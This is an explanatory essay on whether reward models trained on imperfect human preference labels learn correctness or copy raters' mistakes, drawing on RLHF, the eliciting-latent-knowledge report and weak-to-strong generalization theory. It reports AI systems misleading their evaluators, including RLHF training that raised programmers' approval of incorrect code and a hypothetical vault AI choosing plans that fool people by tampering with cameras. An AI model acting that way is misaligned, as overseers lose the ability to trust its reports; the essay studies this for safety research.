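# Do strong reward models copy their raters' errors or use their own knowledge?

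## What does it mean for a reward model to copy its raters' errors?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number rating the answer. AI developers use it as a stand-in for human judgment when they train chatbots, because nobody can pay people to read every answer a model produces during training. It is part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

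The people who supply the preferences make mistakes. Developers build the reward model from a large language model, which may be able to detect some of those mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code in which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent around fifty minutes on each example. OpenAI's models still caught substantially more of the bugs.

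A reward model trained on such people's labels might learn to predict the raters' verdicts, including their mistakes. Or it might use the labels to identify a notion of quality that it already has, and end up more accurate than the raters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reasoned that ordinary training favours imitating the raters, errors included, but that a model that can write complicated code can presumably also tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user wanted.

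### How a preference becomes a score

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. To turn this base model into a reward model, developers replace the layer that outputs words with a small layer that converts the network's last internal state into a score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model that has already had some training as an assistant, and trains it for one pass through a set of human preference pairs. Longer training gave worse results. The finished reward model presumably learned most of what it can represent before it was trained on any raters' labels.

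Each training example is a prompt, two answers, and a preference label, which records the answer that the rater judged better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters; adding 100 to both changes nothing. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice:

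$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences. The formula has no term for correctness, and the textbook warns that the score stands for whatever the annotator used to judge the sampled answers.

If a reward model scores the truly better of two answers 2 points above the other, it gives that answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred. The loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13, if the rater agrees, and −log 0.12, or 2.13, if the rater picks the worse answer. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so the wrong label has a weight of 0.88 and the right label 0.12, a ratio of about seven to one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents this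 weighting as useful because it concentrates training on hard pairs, but the formula doesn't distinguish pairs the model has misjudged from pairs the rater has misjudged.

The gap between the two scores depends on all the labels for similar pairs, so one wrong label doesn't decide it. Suppose that 12 in every 100 labels on pairs like this one are wrong. At a gap of 2 points, the model gives the better answer a probability of about 0.88. Each of the 88 right labels then pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.12, and each of the 12 wrong labels pushes them together with a weight of 0.88. The totals are equal, so the gap stays at 2 points, with the better answer well ahead. In general, the gap settles where the model's probability for each answer matches the share of raters who chose it, provided the model has enough data and flexibility to fit that share.

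### Random and systematic error

McAleese and colleagues give an example of a mistake that raters could easily miss. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". The path of a folder named "/safedir_private" starts with the same characters, so the function would open the files in there as well. The check seems sensible, and a casual test would not reveal the mistake.

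A rater might compare that code, which is neatly laid out and has helpful comments, with a plainer answer that works correctly because it compares whole folder names. If the rater chooses the buggy code by clicking the wrong button, that is random error. It has nothing to do with the content, and the next rater probably won't repeat it. But the rater might instead read both answers, miss the bug and prefer the nicer presentation. This error is systematic because the next rater may well make it for the same reason, and anyone who knows what the two answers look like could predict it.

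These errors have very different effects on the scores. Wrong clicks at a rate of 12% leave the better answer 2 points ahead, as above. But if 70% of raters miss the bug and choose the polished code, the best fit to their labels puts the correct answer 0.85 points below the buggy one. Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help, because their labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

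A systematic error can shift a reward model's scores even if only a minority of raters make it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. If a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to favour some style of answer, the labels for an evenly matched pair split 53:47 instead of 50:50, and the fitted scores differ by 0.12. More data averages out independent errors that centre on zero, but it doesn't remove this shift. The figures are illustrative, and the paper presents the effect of stress as a hypothesis and doesn't measure it, but the algebra holds for any shared bias.

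Real labels mix both kinds of error, and the mix depends on the question. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the expected loss on each input as a weighted average. The weight on the wrong answer is the error rate for that input, so the wrong signal dominates where the rate is high. They also ran an automated checker over five public preference datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels as suspect. Those percentages are rough, because a checker of this sort looks for labels that clash with the pattern of the rest. It can flag an unusual taste as an error, and it would tend to miss errors that follow a pattern.

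Better evidence comes from tasks where a computer can verify the right choice. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 18 software developers compared pairs of programs, with three developers on each pair. The majority verdict scored 84.9% on which program was correct, but only 59.7% on which was secure. The security score was low mostly because the developers judged 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and each tie counted as half right. The scoring implies that when they did name a winner, they were right about 87% of the time. So they mostly missed the flaw rather than preferring the vulnerable program. If they had been forced to choose for a preference dataset, their choices on the tied pairs would have reflected something other than security, and presentation is an obvious candidate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns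 that a labeler may prefer a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

AI raters also make systematic errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators that could not run the code preferred the correct solution in only 26% to 42% of pairs. Random guessing would have averaged 50%, so random noise can't explain the result. GPT-4 had written the incorrect solutions, and the paper suggests the annotators may have favored a style close to their own.

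### Correctness, rater opinion or a shortcut

Suppose a reward model has trained on labels like these and now agrees with most of them. What has it learned? It might score answers by whether they are correct, so far as the base model's knowledge reaches. It might score them by what raters would say. Or it might have picked up a shortcut, a surface feature such as length or tidy comments that happens to go with good answers in the training data. (The literature on drawing out what models know has the terms "direct translator" for a model that reports what it represents as true and "human simulator" for one that reports what a human would conclude.)

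The labels alone often can't separate these. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the Bradley–Terry objective contains the rater's verdict but not the quality that decided it, and the paper argues that models therefore tend to latch onto surface correlations. On easy pairs all three rules give the same answer. The file-opening task shows where they part:

| Pair of answers | Rule: correctness | Rule: rater opinion | Rule: tidy comments |
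|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well-commented code against bare code that crashes at once | Correct code | Correct code | Correct code |
| Correct, plain code against well-commented code with the subtle path bug | Correct code | Buggy code | Buggy code |
| Correct, plain code against well-commented code that crashes at once | Correct code | Correct code | Crashing code |

A reward model that prefers the polished code with the path bug has made the same mistake as the raters, but it may have learned to reward comments rather than to predict raters. The pair with the crashing code distinguishes these two explanations, because a model that only counts comments will miss a crash that a rater who runs the program will notice.

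Liu and colleagues trained models to choose between programs, using training pairs with the comments removed. When the researchers put comments back into the test programs, one model's accuracy at picking the correct program fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. The models can't simply have copied this weakness from human raters who compared commented code, because language models had generated the training pairs, partly from records of real code changes. The researchers suspect that the models favour text resembling their own output.

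*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between three rewards: one for what is actually correct, one for what human evaluators approve within their time limit, and one from the automatic proxy used in training. The proxy inherits weaknesses from the human evaluators it imitates, but it can also depart from their opinions by relying on shortcuts.

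### Measuring how far a model gets past its supervisor

To find out whether a model has outgrown its labels, researchers need a task with known right answers. Burns and colleagues used a small model as the supervisor, meaning the source of the training labels, and a larger model as the student. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to serve as a ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

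$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 62% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 2 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it matches the ceiling model.

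PGR measures accuracy, so it is a weaker test of copying than one might expect. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, but so does one that makes the same number of entirely different mistakes. In the example with two possible answers per question, the supervisor is wrong on 40 questions in 100 and the student on 38. All 38 of the student's errors could be on questions the supervisor also got wrong, or none of them could be. For this reason Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor agree, and looked separately at the questions the supervisor got wrong, which seems a more direct test of copying.

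The ratio is also unreliable when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports PGR values of 1537.5% and −1315.4% for reward models. The denominator, which is the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, must have been tiny. In such cases the plain accuracies are more informative.

### Why the errors matter

A reward model's mistakes can spread because developers train another model to score well on its judgments. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" for this reason. If the reward model consistently gives polished, buggy code a higher score, training encourages the chatbot to produce it.

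Wen and colleagues saw something close to this with real programmers. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which was a simple imitation of how people check code rather than a trained reward model. Training against that reward barely changed how often the programs were correct. But the programmers, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it, wrongly approved 47.9% of incorrect programs after the training, up from 29.6% before.

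A rater can at least try out a short program in ten minutes. Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which people could not reliably judge to be safe or unsafe to run. Developers would then rely on the reward model's scores in cases that no rater could have labelled properly, so it would matter a great deal whether the model had learned to recognise safe code or code that looks safe to a rater.

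## Why might training on flawed labels produce a simulator of human judgment?

The best-known argument that training on flawed labels might produce a simulator of human judgment comes from a thought experiment about guarding a diamond. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a neural network to report facts that it used to make a prediction but that nobody can see in its output. The report isn't about reward models, but much of its argument applies to them, and the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" come from it.

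### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The SmartVault is a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

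Some plans lose the diamond but still produce good footage, for example by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

So they add a second output to the network, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't reliably label the hard cases, in which the footage would fool them, so they label easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the building and any tampering is obvious. They hope that the reporter also answers honestly in the hard cases.

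To see what the reporter might learn instead, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts its position into the human's terms. A human simulator does not use those variables. It works out what a person who saw the predicted footage and the actions would conclude, and outputs that conclusion.

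Both reporters answer the easy questions correctly. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. A system that chose its plans by the simulator's answers would in effect search for plans that fool people.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on the report, argues that a reporter is a simulator because of its structure and that its goals have little to do with it, though the word "simulator" can suggest a model that is trying to please someone. The simulator works out its own answer from the footage, even though it could have looked the answer up in the predictor. Reasoning as a person would is only one way of doing that. Other ways could fit the training questions just as well and also fail on harder ones. A crude example would be a reward model that relies on tidy comments.

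Better labels only partly solve the problem. Suppose a person plans a trick with the SmartVault and then labels the result correctly, even though an onlooker would have missed the trick. A reporter that simulates the onlooker would get these labels wrong. But a reporter could fit them by reasoning as thoroughly as possible with human concepts, for instance by checking every software flaw the planner might have thought of. It would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. A reporter could learn to simulate whatever process produces the labels, including labellers helped by AI assistants.

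### From the vault to the reward model

In a reward model, the base model corresponds to the predictor, the score to the reporter's answer, and the preference labels to the human answers. In the file-opening example, a direct translator would score the plain, correct program higher, while a human simulator would score the polished program with the path bug higher.

The correspondence is loose in several places. The predictor learned from camera footage, so its information about tampering didn't pass through anyone's opinion. A base model learned mostly from text that people wrote. That text includes plenty of evidence about whether code works, such as error messages and bug reports. But if the writers all shared a misconception, a model could predict their text very well without representing the truth, and a translator would then have no representation of the truth to translate.

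The SmartVault questions also have definite answers. Christiano and colleagues consider only cases in which the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening. Whether a program opens the wrong files is one such question. Choosing the better of two poems is a matter of taste, and a model of the raters' taste may be what the developer wants.

Another difference is that Christiano and colleagues require the finished system to keep predicting about as well as before, while a reward model doesn't have to keep predicting text. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so it could in principle erode knowledge that isn't needed to match the labels.

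A reward model scores each answer separately, which limits how well it can simulate human judgment. It can't reproduce a judgment that depends on what else the rater saw beside the answer or on how tired the rater was. At best, it can simulate a typical rater's reaction to the text.

### With perfect labels, the two tie

The report makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that when the labels contain no mistakes, the translator and the simulator give identical answers and so have identical losses. Which one training produces then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, makes the same point about a chatbot. If its trainers never make a mistake, training on their answers doesn't favor learning the truth over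 learning what the questioner believes.

The second claim concerns mistakes that follow a pattern. If raters regularly choose polished code with a hidden bug, the simulator predicts their labels correctly where the translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues write that learning would then favour the simulator, "which correctly copies the mistake".

These problems need different remedies. Correcting the labels removes the simulator's advantage, but the simulator and the translator then fit the labels equally well. A training procedure biased towards translation would favour the translator in that case, but enough label errors could still outweigh the bias.

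Christiano and colleagues consider breaking the tie between the translator and the simulator by penalising complex reporters, but they find a case in which the penalty favours the simulator. The translator may be simpler, because it only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor, whereas a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. But people stay the same as AI improves, so the simulator doesn't need to become more complex, while the translator does if the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, and that distance has no obvious limit.

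Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this imaginary world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and have come to think in terms of kinds of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally and one of size 13 that moves in a straight line at twice the speed.

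To report whether an object is at some location, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, while the simulator only has to store how objects behave. If each object consisted of a million cells, the translator's description would grow in proportion, but the rules of behaviour would grow much less. Once objects are large enough, the simulator is the shorter program. It may also be faster, since the translator has to match every cell.

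This shows that the simulator can be simpler in a world designed to keep the two vocabularies far apart. A language model learned many of its concepts from people's own words, so its vocabulary is presumably closer to theirs. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that language models mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the processing is quite alien.

Christiano's earlier *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) gives a different reason to expect the simulator to be simple. A model that predicts the world well already predicts people, because people are part of the world. The simulator can reuse that part of the model and needs little more than a pointer to it. The translator has to define the meaning of human language again, in terms of the model's internal concepts. As an illustration, Christiano made up description lengths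 of 1,000 bits for the simulator and 10,000 for the translator.

This reason applies more directly to reward models, because a base model spends all of pretraining predicting what people write. The later report treats it as secondary. It argues that a reporter kept away from the predictor's model of people could still build its own, so a solution would have to handle that case anyway. Another objection, discussed in the next section, is that pretraining may have made correctness as easy to pick out as human judgment.

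### With errors, the simulator fits better

The argument from errors doesn't depend on any of these assumptions about simplicity. Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki article, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, had already focused on errors. In its example, one person puts objects in front of an AI's camera, and a second presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The button press is the last step in a causal chain: a farm grows the strawberry, the first person puts it on a pedestal, and the second sees it, recognises it and moves a finger. The trainers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the label records only the button press.

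A concept from further along the chain reflects everything that came earlier, including anything that went wrong. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. If the model has information about the banana peel, it can explain that label with a concept of what makes the person press the button, but not with a concept of strawberries.

A reward model has no such information because it reads only text. Slips of this kind are therefore random error that it can't predict, and they worsen the translator's and the simulator's fit to the labels equally. Yudkowsky's other example is closer to the raters' problem. If some convincing fake strawberries get into the training data, the best fit to the labels includes a model of what makes a person believe that something is a strawberry. The cause of the labeling mistake is then in the input, as it is with polished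 code.

Yudkowsky also expects the problem to appear only once a system is capable enough to model its raters. A system that understands strawberries but not people can't model the raters' judgment, even though doing so would fit the labels better, so it may learn the intended concept. If this is right, good results from weak reward models would be little evidence about strong ones.

### How many labels would the simulator need?

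An idealised calculation shows how a bias towards translation trades off against errors. Suppose training chose between two hypotheses, the translator and the simulator, by weighing each one's prior probability against its fit to the labels. Both can be measured in nats, the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms. Let the translator start K nats ahead, so it is $e^K$ times as probable as the simulator before any labels arrive.

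Now let 10% of the labels be wrong. The translator can identify the better answer but can't predict the errors, so it does best to give the better answer a probability of 0.9, which takes a score gap of 2.2 points. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, when the label is right, and −ln 0.1, or 2.303, when the label is wrong. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325 \text{ nats per label.}$$

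A simulator that predicts every error has almost zero loss, so its loss is 0.325 nats per label lower than the translator's. It makes up an initial deficit of K nats after K/0.325 labels.

Real raters are less predictable than that. Suppose that they always choose wrongly on 2% of the items, which the simulator can recognise, and that the remaining errors fall at random among the other 98%. A fifth of the errors are then predictable. The simulator has no loss on the 2%, but on the rest it still has to allow for an error rate of 8 in 98. Writing $h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ for the lowest average loss at error rate $p$, its gain is

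$$h(0.1) - 0.98 \times h(8/98) = 0.325 - 0.277 = 0.048 \text{ nats per label.}$$

With K set at 10,000, the results are as follows:

| Share of errors that the simulator can predict | Gain per label (nats) | Labels needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| All (10% of items) | 0.325 | about 31,000 |
| A fifth (2% of items) | 0.048 | about 208,000 |
| A hundredth (0.1% of items) | 0.0023 | about 4.3 million |
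| None | 0 | never |

The value of K is invented, and the true value might be far smaller, far larger or even negative. Christiano's illustrative figures would put the simulator 9,000 bits, or about 6,200 nats, ahead before the first label. Whatever the value of K, any steady gain eventually outweighs it. Christiano concluded that if people keep collecting labels, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will arrive at the simulator however good its inductive bias is.

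A rater's mistake favours the simulator only if the model can detect the mistake. Suppose a rater counts the chairs in a room and misses a hidden one. As Christiano points out in the same post, this does no harm if the model hasn't detected the chair either. The translator would then give the same wrong count as the rater. A stronger base model can detect more of the raters' mistakes, so more labels favour the simulator over the translator, which is a reason to worry about strong reward models in particular.

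Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation. It changes the base model's weights in small steps that lower the loss, and never compares two finished programs. One reader of Christiano's post objected on these grounds that it was unclear what "spending bits" could mean for a neural network. Someone pointed out in reply that a common penalty on changes to the weights is equivalent to a prior probability over them. The picture therefore has some basis, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate K for a real model.

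A reward model could also fall between the two hypotheses, translating in general but making an exception for polished code. Suppose that the exception takes 100 nats to encode. It saves about 2.3 nats on every wrong label that it predicts with near certainty, so it gives a net saving after about 43 such labels. A complete simulator would need thousands to reach that point. If anything like this calculation holds, a reward model would learn the raters' most common errors one at a time, and could still judge most answers by their quality.

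### Proposals for living with imperfect labels

Christiano and colleagues think label errors are the more tractable of the two problems, and they deal with them in an appendix. Their main reason is that a training procedure biased towards the translator would automatically tolerate some errors, as a positive K does above. They think it makes sense to find such a procedure first and then ask how clean the labels have to be. They also see several ways to reduce the errors or their effect.

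One is a more forgiving loss. Ordinary training penalises any departure from the labeller's answer, even a harmless one. They would instead give the model's answer a loss of 1 if a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, and 0 otherwise. For preference labels, the nearest equivalent is probably to train only on pairs the rater is sure about. That removes a good deal of arbitrary variation, but not the error over the path bug, because a rater who has missed the bug may still be sure.

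A second proposal for avoiding confident mistakes of this kind is to train an AI critic that points out how the labeller might be wrong. The labeller can then withhold judgment, even often, as long as enough confident labels remain and almost none of them are wrong. Christiano and colleagues say the error rate might need to be one in a billion, and think this may be achievable with enough care. McAleese and colleagues tested bug-finding models that are roughly this sort of critic. The models caught more bugs than human reviewers, but that is still far from one error in a billion.

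Training on fewer labels would help too. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would leave most training sets with no errors. But the authors warn against reducing the number of labels needed by letting the reporter share weights with the predictor, since that might make it easier for the reporter to reuse the predictor's model of people. A reward model starts with nearly all its weights taken from the base model, so it runs this risk.

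They also suggest looking for the labels that cause the model to simulate raters. If a handful of examples switch the model from translation to simulation, those examples should have an unusually large effect on how it answers questions where the two differ. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's behaviour, might identify them, and people could then discard them or relabel them more carefully. This seems promising for rare mistakes. But if raters make the same mistake on 2% of 100,000 items, there are 2,000 such labels, and no single one would have an unusually large effect.

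If they had to cope with a powerful system at short notice, the authors would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A simulator should raise an alarm only when a person would, so even a lone alarm deserves attention. For reward models, the equivalent is to take one low score seriously even when the other models score an answer highly. The method fails if none of the models is a translator on the point in question, or if training has rewarded them for raising alarms.

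### The 2022 prize and its counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose training methods that would produce a translator. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals in early 2022 and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. A prize meant that a proposal survived every counterexample on the organisation's list so far. The organisation then described new counterexamples for the winners. These are some of the ideas, including several that earned only an honourable mention:

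| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed, to choose among stories that a person would find believable |
| Reward reporters whose answers are useful to a second AI | The reporter passes information to the second AI through its phrasing, or through made-up answers about things nobody can observe |
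| Penalise reporters that would help another model to predict people | The reporter contains a scrambled simulator that no other model can make use of |
| Penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes slightly | If the predictor stores sentences, adding "not" is a slight change that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers jump as well |
| Train several reporters and select those that agree | Simulators can agree with each other too |

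Another proposal was to train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with a reporter that differs as little as possible from the previous one. The first predictor is simple, so its reporter should be a translator, and because each change is small, later reporters should remain translators. This matches a hope that the organisation describes as common among machine learning researchers, that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because honesty only requires small updates.

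In the counterexample, a predictor acquires a second way of predicting the world, with no intermediate steps between the old way and the new. The reporter then needs a new translator for the second way, and adding a simulator instead may be easier. The Alignment Research Center expects the resulting reporter to translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

Nearly all of these counterexamples depend on the simulator being much simpler or faster than the translator. Where that is false, some of the proposals might work, and some might be unnecessary.

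### What training could find and what it usually finds

The counterexamples come from a deliberately pessimistic approach. Christiano and colleagues describe it as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would fail. A win for the breaker therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that gradient descent, starting from an actual language model, would usually produce the simulator.

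*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, since translating what the model already represents may be the most natural way to answer. The report addresses the worst case out of concern that a method that suits current systems could fail, with little warning, soon after AI overtakes people in important areas. That concern is a good reason to look for a guarantee, but it gives little guidance on how far to trust a particular reward model today.

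Researchers disagreed widely about the typical case. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano reported from years of conversations that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect capable models to learn to report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers are very sceptical. A comment on the post notes that the same question arises when the labels are people's comparisons between answers, as they are for reward models.

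Another of Christiano's posts, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), proposed testing this on language models. One commenter put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%, and thought that attempts to train for plausible-seeming answers had mostly produced such answers. The commenter had more hope for scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. A negative result wouldn't count against that approach.

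Christiano replied that honesty might carry over to new cases more readily than good decisions do, because the same rule for translating a model's internal concepts into words applies everywhere, whereas no single rule produces good decisions. A reward model has to both translate and decide. Detecting that a program opens the wrong files is close to translation, but weighing that against clear comments and a friendly explanation is a decision, and the raters' labels may be the model's only guide to making it.

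## Why might knowledge from pretraining outweigh the errors in the labels?

The calculation in the previous section used a made-up value for K, the direct translator's head start. Optimists about reward models think, in effect, that pretraining makes the real head start large. A base model presumably has some internal representation of whether a program works. Training then only has to select that representation from the many others that could determine the score, rather than teach the model what correctness is, and preference labels with some errors may be good enough to do this.

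Suppose the base model has a million features that could serve as the score, and that one tracks correctness while the rest are unrelated to the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the correctness feature has an average loss of 0.325 nats per label and an unrelated feature has 0.693, a difference of 0.368. Identifying one feature among a million takes about ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, so roughly 40 labels would be enough.

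The calculation fails if another of the million features tracks what raters would say, because that feature fits the labels even better. So the optimistic argument holds only if correctness is easy to pick out and the raters' mistakes are hard to express using what the model already represents.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, puts Burns and colleagues' explanation of their results in Bayesian terms. On this reading, the labels are stronger evidence for the weak supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth. The essay *Alignment By Default* considers a much more ambitious version, in which a powerful model learns human values from unlabelled data, a far harder task than judging whether a program opens the wrong files. Its author gave about a 10% chance that AI on its current course would end up aligned in some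 such way.

### When the student can't express the error

Theorists have mostly studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple bound for students that learn numerical scores:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

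Here "disagreement" is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's, and each error is the average squared difference from the true scores. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student reproduces the supervisor's scores exactly, the disagreement is zero and the bound is 0.30, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

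The theorem assumes that the student can express the true scores, and that it finds the function closest to the supervisor's scores among all those it can express. These functions must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. A student meets this last condition if it keeps its pretrained network fixed and trains only a final linear layer.

The proof treats each scoring function as a point, with closer points giving more similar scores. The functions available to the student form a region that contains the truth, and the supervisor is usually outside it. Training finds the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

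A small example shows what this means for a reward model. Take four equally common kinds of program, with a true score of 1 for programs that work and 0 for programs with a bug. The supervisor mistakes polished, buggy programs for working ones and gives them 1. The table shows the best fit to the supervisor's scores for three linear students:

| Scorer | Plain, works | Polished, works | Plain, buggy | Polished, buggy | Disagreement with supervisor | Error |
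|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Student that represents whether the program works | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Student that also represents polish | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Student that also represents "polished and buggy" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three students can represent the correct scores exactly, but the more of the supervisor's mistake a student can also represent, the worse it does. The student with no feature for polish can't raise the score of polished, buggy programs without also raising the score of plain, buggy ones. It gives both 0.5 and still ranks every working program above every buggy one. The student with a feature for polish can represent part of the mistake, and it scores a polished, buggy program the same as a plain, working one. The student that also represents the combination of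 polish and bugs copies the supervisor's scores exactly.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact formula for the error of the simplest linear students. It is the error the student would have made with correct labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. In the table, that part is half of the supervisor's error for the first student, three quarters for the next and all of it for the last.

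The supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of the student's accuracy. Li and Cai give an example in which supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, produce students with an error of either 3 or 6. They also show that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to predict the student's accuracy. They construct two cases that look identical without correct labels, but the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other.

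Charikar and colleagues' bound gets looser if no function available to the student matches the truth exactly. If the best one has an error of ε, the bound rises by an amount proportional to √ε. An ε of only 0.01 has a square root of 0.1, so it could cancel the whole gain in the example with 0.30 and 0.10.

Something like this happened when Charikar and colleagues trained students to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. With their best supervisor, the simple bound (the supervisor's error minus the disagreement) was 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07. The same calculation could still be used to identify the supervisor that produced the best student. When the researchers swapped the roles in a simulation, giving the supervisor the better representation, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost, so a student that disagrees with its supervisor isn't necessarily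 correcting it.

The theorem is also limited to numerical scores with squared loss, so it doesn't directly cover preference labels, which are choices between two answers. Li and Cai cite later work that extends it to other losses. The requirement of a convex set is harder to get around. Developers usually train the reward model's whole network, and a large network can presumably fit almost any pattern in the labels.

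### When similar answers have correct labels

Even a flexible student may be penalised in training for copying errors if it treats similar inputs alike. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call two inputs neighbours if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other. If wrongly labelled examples tend to have correctly labelled neighbours, and the student nearly always gives neighbours the same answer, it can't copy a wrong label without also getting some correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which raises its training loss.

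The strength of this effect depends on a number c, which measures how well the two groups of examples are connected. If c is 0.8, a set containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same verdict, and whose disagreement with the labels is not too large, the bound within one class of examples is

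$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

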